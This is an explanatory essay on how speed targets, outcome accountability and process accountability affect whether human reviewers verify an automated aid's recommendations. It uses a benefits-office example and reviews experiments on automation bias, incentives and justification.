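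The argument depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can increase both. For example, the reviewer may have to quote the earnings from the claimant's latest payslip in each refusal letter. Reading the payslip before she decides then saves her time on the letter, so she has some reason to read it even when she is in a hurry. Whether a speed target harms checking therefore depends partly on how the office has arranged the work.

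Holmström and Milgrom wrote about pay, and their argument applies only partly to accountability. A reviewer who expects to have to explain a low count has much the same motive as one who loses money for it. However, a pay formula counts only what it measures, while a supervisor who calls her in to discuss her speed may also have seen a complaint about a wrong refusal. If the reviewer thinks this could happen, she will keep some attention on the quality of her decisions. A weekly ranking sent by email, with no conversation, works much more like a pay formula.

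People may also resist pressure to sacrifice accuracy. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of how people detect faults with AI help, cites a broad range of psychology experiments in which participants put accuracy before speed even when the payoffs favoured speed, almost as if they had a moral duty to avoid errors. This should make a speed target less harmful than the arithmetic implies. But the target can still do harm, since a simple instruction lowered people's accuracy by ten points in the response-time experiment. A reviewer who feels a duty to avoid errors may also not realise she has made one, because she never finds out about most of the wrong recommendations she accepts.

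### When a narrow target does no harm

A narrow target can even encourage verification if the person can't meet it without reading the independent cue. Suppose the office holds the reviewer accountable for how quickly she records the date of each claimant's latest payslip, and the date appears only in the file, so she has to open it. In the claim where the aid has counted earnings from a job that ended in March, the date gives her a good chance of noticing the mistake. If a software update later adds the date to the aid's screen, the target will no longer have this effect, because she can meet it faster without opening the file.

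A target like this also protects only the part of the job it covers. In Skitka's first flight study, 78 of the 100 events involved gauges and 22 involved waypoints on the map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directives for six others, with each kind of failure spread equally over three types of event, two of which involved gauges. A student accountable for reading out the gauges would therefore have had the right information in view for four of the six failures of each kind. The other two of each kind involved the map, which she might have looked at less than before.

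Speed targets do little damage when reviewers have time to spare. In the table above, a reviewer who checks everything closes 80 claims a day, so she can meet a minimum of 70 and still take a break, but she can meet a minimum of 100 only by checking less. If the office ranks its reviewers against each other, even a large amount of spare time can disappear, because anyone can move up by checking less and the others then have to do the same to keep their place. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer on supervising AI agents, argues that the organisations that deploy these systems determine whether users have the time and authority to act on what they find. However conscientious a reviewer is, she will run out of time to check everything if her manager keeps raising the minimum.

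An office could also include the time spent redoing wrong decisions in its measure of speed. Suppose every wrong decision comes back to the reviewer and takes her 30 minutes to redo. Accepting a recommendation unread is then still slightly faster, at an average of 5.8 minutes per claim compared with 6.18 for checking it. If a returned claim counts as an hour, accepting takes 7.6 minutes and checking 6.36, so a reviewer who wants the best speed score should check. But many wrong refusals never come back, because the claimants don't appeal. If only one in three wrong decisions comes back, a returned claim has to count as about 111 minutes before checking becomes faster, and the reviewer has to care about a delay that may be months away.

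Checking less can sometimes improve results. The quality-control study also cites evidence that people often make a combined system perform worse by intervening to improve the automation. In the reviewer's case, checking 100 claims would catch about 5.4 of the aid's six errors. If it also led her to overturn more than about five or six of the 94 correct recommendations, perhaps because a payslip confused her, she would make fewer wrong decisions by accepting everything. A speed target would then improve her results, but only because her checking caused more errors than it prevented. Her manager could find out whether this is happening by counting how many of the recommendations she overturned were correct, which a record of her speed can't show.

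## Being answerable for whether the decision was right

Suppose head office takes the counter off the wall and judges the benefits reviewer by how many of her decisions were right. Accepting every recommendation unread no longer makes her look good, because each wrong decision can now count against her. But as Patil and colleagues point out, people under outcome accountability learn that their judgments must be accurate but get no guidance on how to make them so. So the reviewer has to work out for herself whether to open the file, which page to read and when to trust the file over the aid.

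Outcome accountability raises L, her own loss from an uncaught error. Whether this is enough to make her check depends on how often the aid is wrong, how likely someone is to trace an error to her, and whether she knows of a check that would reveal it.

### The chance that an error comes back

In the earlier example, the benefit of a check, q × d × L, was 0.06 × 0.9 × 30, or 1.62 minutes, which was less than the two minutes it took. Now suppose head office adds a penalty that she minds as much as 60 minutes of extra work, but can impose it only if it traces the error to her. If r is the chance of that, the benefit of a check becomes

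q × d × (L + 60r)

If head office traces three errors in ten, the benefit is 0.06 × 0.9 × 48, or 2.59 minutes, and she checks. If it traces one in ten, the benefit is 0.06 × 0.9 × 36, or 1.94 minutes, and she doesn't. The tipping point is a tracing rate of just under 12%. The next table shows that this rate changes a lot when the aid or the check changes.

| Aid's error rate | Share of errors a check reveals | Chance of tracing needed before she checks |
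|---|---|---|
| 6% | 90% | 12% |
| 3% | 90% | 73% |
| 2% | 90% | Even certain tracing is not enough |
| 6% | 50% | 61% |
| 6% | 30% | Even certain tracing is not enough |

A software update that halves the aid's error rate could therefore lead her to stop checking, even though head office is as strict as before. She would then sign about three wrong decisions in every 100 claims, compared with 0.6 when she was checking the less accurate aid. If the only check she knows is a poor one, she may never start checking, and would then sign all six of the original aid's wrong decisions in every 100 claims.

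Head office is also more likely to trace some kinds of error than others. A claimant she wrongly refuses may appeal, but few people complain about a payment they should not have received. If head office traces 30% of wrong refusals and 5% of wrong payments, a check is worth 2.59 minutes when the aid recommends refusing and 1.78 minutes when it recommends paying, so she would open the file only for recommended refusals. She would probably pay the claim with two different addresses without looking, since the aid fails to flag the mismatch. Outcome accountability would then do little to reduce omission errors in this office, and it might also lead her to pay doubtful claims because a wrong payment is safer for her than a wrong refusal.

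An appeal can also take months. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments appear to have been short. His own experiment tested a related question, whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their own and the automated partner's scores, so a later interview may change behavior even if no supervisor is watching. But Wilkins found no significant difference in how prepared the players felt to justify their decisions, which was his measure of accountability, and he calls the results inconclusive. Players who think nobody is collecting data may also care less about the game.

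### Accountability with an unreliable aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment, in which accountability for accuracy reduced automation bias, is the most direct evidence that an outcome target can help. The other published experiment that Wilkins found is harder to classify. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task. In real combat, such errors can mean firing on one's own side or failing to recognize an enemy. An automated aid, 60% reliable for some students and 80% reliable for others, helped them search the display. Only some of the students were accountable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but among accountable students this difference disappeared.

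The abstract divides the students only into accountable and non-accountable groups, without specifying what the accountable ones had to answer for. They might have expected to explain their accuracy, their reasoning or their performance in general. The researchers counted errors, but participants don't necessarily have to answer for what researchers measure, so this may not have been outcome accountability. The experiment is therefore evidence that some form of accountability can help people who work with an unreliable aid, but it can't show which form.

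The difference between the two aids could have disappeared because accountable students made fewer errors with the 60% aid or because they made more with the 80% aid. Shah and Bliss conclude that accountability may improve identification, which suggests that they saw an improvement. But the groups were small, with only 13 students each if the students were split evenly among the four combinations of aid and accountability.

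The inequality suggests why accountability might matter most with a bad aid. If the aid is wrong 6% of the time, a two-minute check that reveals 90% of errors is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would lose the person more than 37 minutes. That threshold falls to about 11 minutes if the aid is wrong 20% of the time, and to less than 6 minutes if it is wrong 40% of the time. Even the mild embarrassment of a laboratory interview might make someone check an aid that fails so often.

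A less encouraging explanation is that the accountable students improved by ignoring the aid. Monfort (2017) reports in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* that, according to earlier meta-analyses, automated systems start to help people rather than interfere with them at about 70% reliability. He warns that this figure is an average over very different studies. But if it roughly applies here, the 60% aid hindered the students, and one who ignored it would have done better. A benefits reviewer who ignored an aid that is right on 94% of claims would probably do worse.

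### When trying harder lowers accuracy

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, studied how people use good but imperfect advice. Participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted whether each had won honors. In one condition they also had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. The researchers told them how accurate it was and warned them that it was hard to beat. According to Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, a review of 74 studies, participants who earned nothing for accuracy generally used the formula and got 66% right. Those who could earn ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right.

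Anyone who had applied the formula every time would have got 70% right. If participants departed from it at random, each departure would have cut the chance of being right from 70% to 30%. On this assumption, the unpaid participants departed from the formula on two of the 20 predictions and the paid ones on three and a half. The paid participants got about half a prediction fewer right per person, which is a small difference but the opposite of what most employers would expect.

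Researchers disagree about what this result means. Patil and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability can motivate people to look for ingenious strategies that make up for inadequate procedures. Camerer and Hogarth think the paid participants tried harder and that this hurt their performance. Camerer and Hogarth's interpretation fits the scores better, because whatever strategies the participants tried were worse than the formula. Participants might have found a better strategy with more practice, but there was little reason to expect this after they had been explicitly warned that the formula was hard to beat.

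Unlike in the benefits office, no machine made a recommendation in this experiment, and participants applied the formula themselves. This is also one of the experiments in which participants supposedly accountable for outcomes received only money and never faced an interviewer.

The participants also seem to have had nothing to check. The formula predicted honors from grades, and the participants saw the same grades, so no further document could reveal which predictions were wrong. In the inequality, d was close to zero. People who want to be right but can't verify the advice can only follow it or overrule it, and someone who is trying hard may feel that following it is not enough. The benefits reviewer can open the file, so her extra effort should do more good, provided she spends it on the file rather than on second-guessing the aid from its one-line explanation.

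Camerer and Hogarth describe another experiment, in which paying people for correct answers made them work longer but mainly reduced errors among those who already had the right skills. Awasthi and Pratt (1990) paid some participants for each judgment problem they answered correctly. These participants spent an average of 5.7 minutes on the task, compared with 4.2 for the others, but the proportion who made errors fell only from 46% to 41%. Among people who scored high on a psychological test of perceptual differentiation, it fell from 44% to 21%.

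Across all 74 studies, incentives most often made no difference to average performance. They were more likely to help when attention and persistence were enough to do the job well. A separate review by Bonner, Young and Hastie, which Camerer and Hogarth summarize, found that incentives often improved performance in detection tasks, such as spotting typos, but found weaker evidence that they helped in judgment tasks. Comparing the addresses on two documents is a lot like spotting typos, so a reviewer who is answerable for errors should get better at it. Deciding whether a self-employed claimant's accounts are plausible takes judgment, and the reviewer could worry about them for an hour without deciding any more accurately.

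Camerer and Hogarth also found that introducing a small incentive where there had been none changed performance more often than increasing an existing one. This is a problem for the inequality, because it assumes that a penalty of 120 minutes adds exactly twice as much as a penalty of 60. If an office's reviewers already fear a failed appeal, making the consequences worse may lead to little more checking.

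### The cost of overruling a good aid

When an aid is right on 94 of 100 claims, overruling it carelessly loses many right decisions. If the reviewer overrules ten recommendations on hunches unrelated to whether the aid is right, she will on average reverse 9.4 correct recommendations and 0.6 wrong ones. Her right decisions fall from 94 to 85.2. With the 70% formula, overruling ten recommendations in 100 this way would lose only four right decisions on average.

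To overrule the aid sensibly, she needs evidence that makes it more likely to be wrong than right on this claim. Before she opens the file, the odds are 94 to 6 that the aid is right, so the evidence has to be about 16 times as common in claims where the aid is wrong as in claims where it is right. A letter confirming that the claimant lost the job in March easily passes this test, because it would hardly ever appear in a claim where the aid had counted the earnings correctly.

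A payslip that merely looks odd may not pass. Suppose a payslip looks odd in half of the claims the aid gets wrong and in a tenth of those it gets right. In 100 claims, an odd payslip would then accompany three wrong recommendations and 9.4 correct ones. If she overrules the aid whenever a payslip looks odd, she will be wrong about three times out of four. But an odd payslip still raises the chance that the aid is wrong from 6% to 24%, which makes it well worth spending two more minutes looking for the letter. Someone who understands this will treat the payslip as a reason to keep checking, while someone who knows only that she mustn't be wrong may treat it as a reason to refuse or pay on the spot.

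The demand may also lead her to agree with the aid more often, because she can point to the computer's recommendation if the decision turns out wrong. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla hypothesize that managers may expect those they answer to will value an algorithm's objectivity, so knowing that it is highly accurate makes them rely on it even more. They also hypothesize that the opposite may happen, because an accuracy rate that is high but not perfect may draw attention to the algorithm's mistakes. If the reviewer thinks head office will forgive an error she makes by following the aid but not one she makes by overruling it, she will follow it even when the file gives her good reason not to.

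### Sensible decisions that end in error

Suppose the reviewer accepts a recommendation from an aid that is nearly always right, and this time it's wrong. Head office will count an error, but it isn't obvious that she acted unreasonably. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards for judging her. Under the common standard, which they call outcome-graded reliance, people should accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. Under strategy-graded reliance, a person relies on an AI appropriately if she accepts its recommendation when she can expect it to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

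Fok and Weld's main example is a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, it makes sense to take the AI's. If the AI turns out to be wrong, her reliance on it was inappropriate by the outcome-graded standard but appropriate by the strategy-graded one. Fok and Weld think the strategy-graded verdict is right.

They have two objections to grading by outcome. Nobody can apply the standard until the result is known, so it can't guide a decision. It can also lead to different verdicts on identical decisions. For example, an AI might predict that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, but one repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a loan officer who accepted both predictions was right to rely on the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although she had no way to tell the two cases apart.

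Outcome-graded reliance isn't quite the same as getting decisions right. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images with an AI that is only 10% accurate but whose explanations always let them tell when it is correct. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise work alone, where Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Avery's expected accuracy is therefore 82% and Blake's is 55%. A manager who counted right decisions would rank Avery far above Blake, even though both rely on the AI almost perfectly.

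Under the strategy-graded standard, a reviewer who would be right on 85% of claims by herself, and who knows only that the aid is right on 94%, should accept every recommendation. She would sign six wrong decisions in every 100, but her reliance on the aid would still be appropriate. Once she reads the employer's letter, she can expect to do better than the aid on that claim, so she should reject the recommendation. Sensible reliance depends on what she knows, which she can change by opening the file, and the standard doesn't determine how much she ought to find out before relying on the aid.

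Fok and Weld discuss what a person might base her expectation on. If she considers only the aid's past record, she will always defer to whichever of the two is better, and together they can't outperform that one alone. She can do better by noticing features of the case. Experienced photographers, for instance, usually leave the camera's exposure on automatic but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. She can also consider the recommendation itself. If an aid almost never errs when it recommends paying, she can accept those recommendations and spend her time on the refusals.

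None of this helps much if the right answer can't be checked. Fok and Weld contrast a maze, where a person can quickly trace a path the AI has highlighted, with a prediction that someone will commit another crime, which depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Of the 29 results they list from studies of AI explanations, the explanation let people verify the answer in only five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Three other results showed the same improvement, but people in those studies did as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. If the reviewer had to predict whether a claimant would find work within six months, making her answerable for the result would mostly mean holding her responsible for luck.

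Patil and colleagues describe this as a problem of risk. An organization that rewards and penalizes results moves risk onto its employees, including risk they can't control, and employees may respond by cutting corners or shirking. The reviewer might leave the complicated claims to her colleagues, as she might if offered an accuracy bonus, and the office would make just as many errors.

### Finding a better check

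Defenders of outcome accountability would say that this underestimates people, because someone who has to get the result right, and may choose how, can discover methods that the procedure leaves out. Patil and colleagues argue that people who focus on the result tend to search for information more actively and are more open to change. They expect this to favor innovation, while people who focus on the approved method may keep using it after it has stopped working.

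For example, the reviewer might notice that most of the aid's errors involve claimants who recently changed jobs. Suppose these claimants file 20 of every 100 claims, and those 20 contain 4.5 of the six wrong recommendations. The office manual requires the same two-minute check on every claim, which takes 200 minutes and catches 5.4 errors. If she checks only the 20 claims with a recent job change, she catches about four errors in 40 minutes. She could then spend another two minutes on each of those claims, perhaps phoning the former employer, and have two hours left. A supervisor who looked only at whether she had done the required check on every file would mark her down for 80 omissions.

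She can only discover this if she finds out where the aid fails, and she learns that slowly from appeals. Suppose she closes 80 claims a day for 20 days and checks all of them, and the aid is wrong on 96 of the 1,600. A good check that catches 90% of the errors lets about ten through, while a poor one that catches 60% lets about 38 through. If head office traces one in ten of the missed errors back to her, she hears about one error with the good check and about four with the poor one, a difference that chance could easily hide.

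Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1989), in *Learning to make decisions*, point out a related difficulty, which is that feedback often mixes information about how a task works with information about how well a person did it. A reviewer who learns that four of her refusals were overturned on appeal knows that something went wrong, but not whether she should have read a different document or read the same one more carefully. The researchers followed this with *Learning From Feedback* (1991), which reports five experiments on learning when mistakes carry larger or smaller penalties. According to Camerer and Hogarth, participants who faced stiff penalties for inaccurate forecasts performed worse overall because they experimented more.

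Camerer and Hogarth point out that some tasks call for experimenting, even at a temporary loss, so that people can learn. In a benefits office, though, the loss falls on claimants. The office can reduce that harm by letting reviewers practice on old claims whose correct answers it already knows. It can then tell them within minutes which errors they missed and which document would have revealed each one.

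Even when someone discovers a method that works, others may not learn of it. Patil and colleagues warn that an organization will have trouble reproducing people's successes if it pays little attention to how they work. If head office sees only that one reviewer has fewer failed appeals than her colleagues, it may give her a bonus without asking about the recent job changes.

### A trial of responsibility for AI errors

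*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes a trial, now in progress, that separates responsibility for an AI's errors from trust in the AI. Participants predict demand for products from two numerical features. In the first experiment, about 400 people recruited online are divided among five groups. One group works without AI. The other four make an initial forecast, see the AI's and then give a final one. The researchers vary what these four groups learn about the AI's development, training data and reliability, and whether responsibility for its errors lies with the participant or with an outside analytics team that monitors and corrects the AI.

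The main measure is weight on advice, which is how far a participant moves from the initial forecast towards the AI's:

(final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (AI forecast − initial forecast)

If a participant first predicts sales of 100, sees an AI forecast of 140 and settles on 130, the weight on the AI's forecast is 0.75. The researchers will also measure how far the final forecasts are from true demand. Together, these measures will show whether people who are responsible for the AI's errors rely on it less, and whether this makes them more accurate. They won't show whether anyone checked the AI's forecast, because a participant could move away from it after careful thought or out of suspicion alone.

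A second experiment of about the same size splits accountability into three parts: who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Separating blame from monitoring is especially relevant to the benefits office, where a reviewer can be fully to blame for an error that nobody will trace to her.

The registry lists the trial as ongoing until December 2027 and gives no results. The trial's overall start date is October 2025 and its intervention start date is 10 January 2026, but the researchers registered it on 30 March 2026. According to the registration, the hypotheses and analysis plan were fixed before data collection, so when the results appear, readers will want to know when the first participants took part.

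## Being answerable for the reasoning

Some supervisors use process accountability. Each week they pick a few claims the benefits reviewer has signed and ask how she reached each decision, rather than how many claims she closed or how many of her decisions failed on appeal.

The reviewer doesn't know which claims the supervisor will pick, so she needs to be able to explain her decision on each one. If she accepted a recommendation without opening the file, her only honest explanation is that she followed it. The supervisor can already see the recommendation, so he will probably ask why she believed it. If she expects that question, she has a reason to ask it herself before she signs.

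### How she prepares for the question

Anticipating objections could strengthen most steps of a check. The reviewer opens the file because she needs to discuss more than the recommendation with her supervisor. She goes to the documents about earnings because the aid's explanation mentions earnings and her supervisor will too. She reads the date on the employer's letter because he may ask what the letter said. If the letter contradicts the aid, she has to explain why she believed one and not the other, and it would be a weak explanation to say that the aid must have information she lacks.

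Process accountability may also help a reviewer act on what she finds. If she must answer for results, she takes a risk whenever she overrules the aid, even for good reasons. If she must answer for her reasoning, she can defend a well-reasoned decision whatever happens later. Patil and colleagues describe a similar explanation from experimental psychology, in which people feel socially safe as long as they use a defensible procedure, whereas the stress of answering for results can make their thinking rigid.

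Omission errors are harder to prevent by making reviewers answerable for their reasoning. When the aid raises no flag, the reviewer has no recommendation to defend, and paying an ordinary-looking claim may not feel like a decision that needs explaining. Accountability would help only if she expected the supervisor to ask how she knew that nothing was wrong with the claim.

An experiment on predicting behavior from personality tests suggests that people take in evidence differently when they expect to justify their judgments. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), some participants learned before seeing the test-takers' answers that they would have to justify their responses, some learned it afterwards, and others had nothing to justify. Those who knew beforehand formed more complex impressions, predicted behavior more accurately and had more appropriate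 confidence in their predictions than either of the other groups. If having to justify their responses had only made people better at defending their conclusions, the timing should have mattered much less.

However, looking for reasons can lead people to whichever reason comes to mind first. *Contingencies*, De Langhe's 2011 dissertation on learning and judgment, describes an experiment by Wilson, Hodges and LaFleur (1995) in which participants formed an impression of someone from 14 descriptions. The researchers then prompted either positive or negative thoughts about the person. Participants who had to analyze why they liked or disliked the person followed the prompted thoughts much more than those who recalled the person's behavior. The aid's one-line explanation could act as a similar prompt. A reviewer who needs a reason for refusing a claim may repeat the "earnings above the limit"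 on her screen to the supervisor, sincerely believing that it was her own reasoning.

### Comparisons with outcome accountability

Psychologists have directly compared process and outcome accountability in several experiments on general judgment. None of the participants worked with an automated aid, so applying the results to checking one is an inference.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to make decision makers respond to evidence instead of continuing to put money into losing projects. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting a minimum target that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and evaluating people on their decision process instead of the outcome. Sticking with a losing project resembles sticking with a recommendation after reading a letter that contradicts it. But unlike a manager who chose the project,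 a reviewer who has just opened a claim has no earlier decision of her own to defend.

The result has also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* entry, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), as failed. They first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not reproduce the effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger accountability manipulation. Simonson and Staw's finding is therefore now weak evidence for process accountability.

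According to De Langhe, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that participants accountable for their process made more consistent and better calibrated judgments than those accountable for outcomes. A person is well calibrated if, for example, she is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure. However, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that process accountability did not improve accuracy in either of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiments. It improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in the other. Discrimination is the ability to tell apart cases that will turn out differently.

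Both abilities could still be useful to someone checking an aid. A reviewer with good calibration knows which claims she is unsure about, so she can spend her time on those. But Hoffmann and colleagues note that the process-accountable participants used irrelevant information more often. A reviewer in the benefits office might similarly open five documents when only the employer's letter matters.

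In an experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo (2002), which De Langhe summarizes, participants judged managers' leadership potential from an interview. Those who had to answer for their process judged more accurately than those who had to answer for the outcome. A score for attentiveness accounted for the difference. It combined attention to the interview, alert posture, note-taking and thoughtfulness afterwards. The experiment is closer to verification than most of the evidence, because the researchers measured what people did with the information as well as how accurate they were. However, participants were given the interview, so they didn't have to decide whether to look for it.

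Doney and Armstrong (1996) studied professional buyers, and Patil and colleagues cite their work as evidence that process accountability leads to a more thorough search for information. A reviewer has to do such a search when she checks the file instead of relying on the recommendation. The buyers also did this kind of work for a living, unlike the undergraduates in De Langhe's experiments.

Near misses may matter more to people who answer for their process. In a study of investment decisions, Markman and Tetlock found that these people invested less in ventures that had nearly failed, and were less satisfied with their decisions after nearly losing, than people who answered only for results. A reviewer who spots the employer's letter just before she signs a refusal has had a near miss. Although the claim counts as a success if she answers only for results, answering for her reasoning may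 lead her to wonder how many letters she has overlooked.

De Langhe knew of one study that had the opposite result. Patil and colleagues report that in research by Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006), pressure to justify a procedure made people fall for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. People can easily justify choosing the better one by saying it beats the inferior one in every way, even if that has no bearing on whether a third option is better still.

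### Adding up the evidence and recognizing a pattern

The most detailed comparison comes from de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. They concluded that process accountability does not help with every kind of judgment.

De Langhe's dissertation gives the full design. In the first experiment, 131 undergraduates learned to predict how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in color, shape and number of buttons, giving eight combinations. On each of 120 trials, a student saw one phone, predicted its popularity on a scale from 0 to 8 and then saw the correct score.

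Before starting, some students learned that they would be evaluated on their judgment strategy, not their accuracy, and would have to justify that strategy in an interview. The others learned that only their accuracy would count. All the students signed a form allowing the researchers to share their evaluation scores with other participants and instructors.

For about half of the students, popularity came from an additive formula, apart from some random noise:

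popularity = 1 + 3A + 2B + C

The three features, A, B and C, were each either 1 or 0. In what De Langhe calls an elemental task, feature A added three points whatever the phone's other features. The other students had a configural task, in which the effect of a feature depended on the others. Adding feature A to a phone with neither of the other features raised its popularity from 1 to 7, but adding it to a phone with both lowered its popularity from 7 to 1, so there was no single value for feature A that a student could learn.

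The second and third experiments used similar tasks, though the third had only an additive version, with four features. The next table shows how much smaller the average prediction error was among students accountable for their process. The figures for the first experiment and the conversions to standard deviations were calculated from De Langhe's results.

| | Students | Scale | Reduction in error, additive task | In standard deviations | Combination task |
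|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 131 | 0–8 | 0.21 | 0.65 | No detectable difference |
| Second experiment | 87 | 0–10 | 0.27 (2.73 to 2.46) | 0.6 | No detectable difference |
| Third experiment | 86 | 0–10 | 0.33 (1.71 to 1.38) | 0.64 | Not included |

The advantage on the additive task is consistent and moderate in size compared with the differences between students. On the combination task, the students who answered for their process did no better than those who answered for outcomes. In the first experiment, they reported working more systematically on both tasks (an average of 3.82 on a five-point scale, against 3.54 for the outcome group), but working systematically was associated with smaller errors only on the additive task.

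Patil and colleagues say these experiments showed that outcome accountability increased performance on configural tasks. De Langhe's figures don't support that, because the small differences on those tasks could easily be due to chance. The experiments give a reason to expect less from process accountability on such tasks, but no reason to think outcome accountability is better.

De Langhe explains the pattern by distinguishing two ways of making a judgment. A person can work out what each feature is worth and add up the values, or remember similar cases and expect the new one to turn out like them. Adding up works well on the additive task and badly on the other, while memory can work on both. De Langhe argues that having to explain a judgment encourages people to add up and leaves their use of memory unchanged. In the third experiment, the researchers fitted a mathematical model of each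 method to the students' predictions. Process accountability increased adding up, but only among students who scored low on a questionnaire about rational thinking. Those who scored high already added up values when they were accountable for outcomes. In the second experiment, process accountability helped only students who scored low on a short test of abstract reasoning. Process accountability might therefore have the least effect on the most analytical reviewers in the benefits office.

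Some of the reviewer's checks resemble the additive task. An old payslip, a missing signature and a letter ending the job each count against the aid's earnings figure, and she can weigh them one at a time and explain the total. In other claims, the meaning of one document depends on another. Two different addresses mean little if the claimant has just moved, but if he hasn't, they may mean that someone else is using his name. An experienced reviewer may notice that such a claim resembles one she saw last year before she can say why. De Langhe's results suggest that expecting an interview would help her with checks like the payslip but do little to help her recognize the pattern.

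However, all of this concerns how people weigh evidence they have already seen. De Langhe's students saw every feature of the phone on every trial and learned the right answer seconds later. In the experiments with automated aids, most people who followed wrong advice had not properly looked at the evidence that contradicted it. Process accountability might make the reviewer much more likely to open the file, or only slightly more likely, and the phone experiments can't show which.

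### Helpful questions or harmful targets

Comparing process accountability with outcome accountability does not show whether process accountability improves judgment or outcome accountability damages it. That requires a group that answers for neither. Hoffmann and colleagues ran two experiments with groups that did not have to justify anything.

In the first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous various bugs were from four visible features. The features worked in combination, so recalling similar bugs was the better method. During 250 training trials, one group had to justify their estimates on 20 randomly chosen trials, clearly enough that another person could make the same judgment from the explanation. A second group had to say how much each feature had contributed to their estimate, and a third did neither. When the groups later judged new bugs, their average errors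 were 6.2, 5.7 and 5.5 respectively on a 50-point scale, and the analysis favored justification having made no difference.

The second experiment used an additive formula, for which De Langhe's results would predict that justification improves accuracy. The average error on the new bugs was 6.2 for the 55 people who had to justify their estimates and 5.8 for the 55 who didn't. The data were about 11 times as likely if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy. Justification didn't change which method people used in either experiment. It only made them slightly less confident on the trials that required it.

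Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may worsen judgment, which could explain why process accountability looked better in earlier studies. If so, an office may see an improvement when it replaces penalties for failed appeals with interviews about reviewers' reasoning, but very little when it adds those interviews where reviewers were not previously accountable for anything. This explanation would also fit the paid participants who abandoned a good formula in the experiment by Arkes and colleagues.

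Hoffmann and colleagues discuss less discouraging explanations. Giving a few justifications to an unseen reader may create less pressure than an interview. All the participants also earned money for accurate estimates, so even those who didn't have to justify anything were partly accountable for outcomes. The experiments therefore tested the effect of adding justification to accuracy pay, a common arrangement at work, but they don't show what either would do alone.

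Hoffmann and colleagues also scored how much information each person's justifications contained. The scores were almost unrelated to accuracy at the end of training, with correlations of −0.03 for the group in the first experiment and 0.16 for the group in the second. Looking for the fullest justifications would not have helped a supervisor find the most accurate participants.

In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on accountability, Sluga asks when process accountability has an advantage, whether that depends on the decision environment, and whether the known effects are robust or depend on conditions that researchers don't yet understand well. One set of experiments uses insight problems, which people tend to solve suddenly and may be unable to explain step by step. Another experiment compares an environment where several weak cues can together outweigh the strongest one with an environment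 where they can't. Stopping at the strongest cue can make a decision worse only in the first environment.

That comparison matters for an aid that is right on 94% of claims. One letter in the file can outweigh the aid's recommendation, so the reviewer has something to gain from reading the file. If nothing in it could, reading it to satisfy a supervisor would waste her time. Sluga's experiment also measures how much information people look up before deciding, separately from whether they decide correctly.

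### Justifying a strategy to work with an AI partner

Wilkins used a simulation game that combined process accountability with an automated partner. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) seems to report the same experiment, in which half of the 40 participants expected to have to justify their strategy. Each participant ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes while the automated agent ran another. Treating a patient required a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon, and participants could give staff to the agent, which shared about as generously as they did. The accountable group's training slides mentioned an interview with a subject-matter expert "to justify your strategies."

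| Average per participant | Expected an interview | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff given to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients treated in own hospital | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated in the agent's hospital | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in both | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and large, between 0.85 and 1.04 standard deviations. The difference in the combined total was not significant. León and colleagues also report that the accountable participants took longer to decide. Expecting to explain a strategy can therefore slow people down and lower their own scores.

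The results don't show that people verify more, because sharing resources is not verification. The agent never recommended a decision that a participant could accept or reject. Participants could give it a nurse without checking its output against an independent source, and could have shared generously even if it was running its hospital badly. Someone who expects an interview may also share because cooperation is easy to justify. The same wish to look cooperative could lead a person to accept more of a decision aid's advice.

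The slower decisions are more suggestive of checking, which takes time. But people also slow down when they hesitate or rehearse what they will say to the interviewer. A log of what the participants looked at before each decision would have helped separate these possibilities. The lower personal scores suggest that reviewers at the benefits office may close fewer claims if they prepare for questions about their reasoning. Their manager should expect that and not treat it as slacking.

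### How offices differ from laboratories

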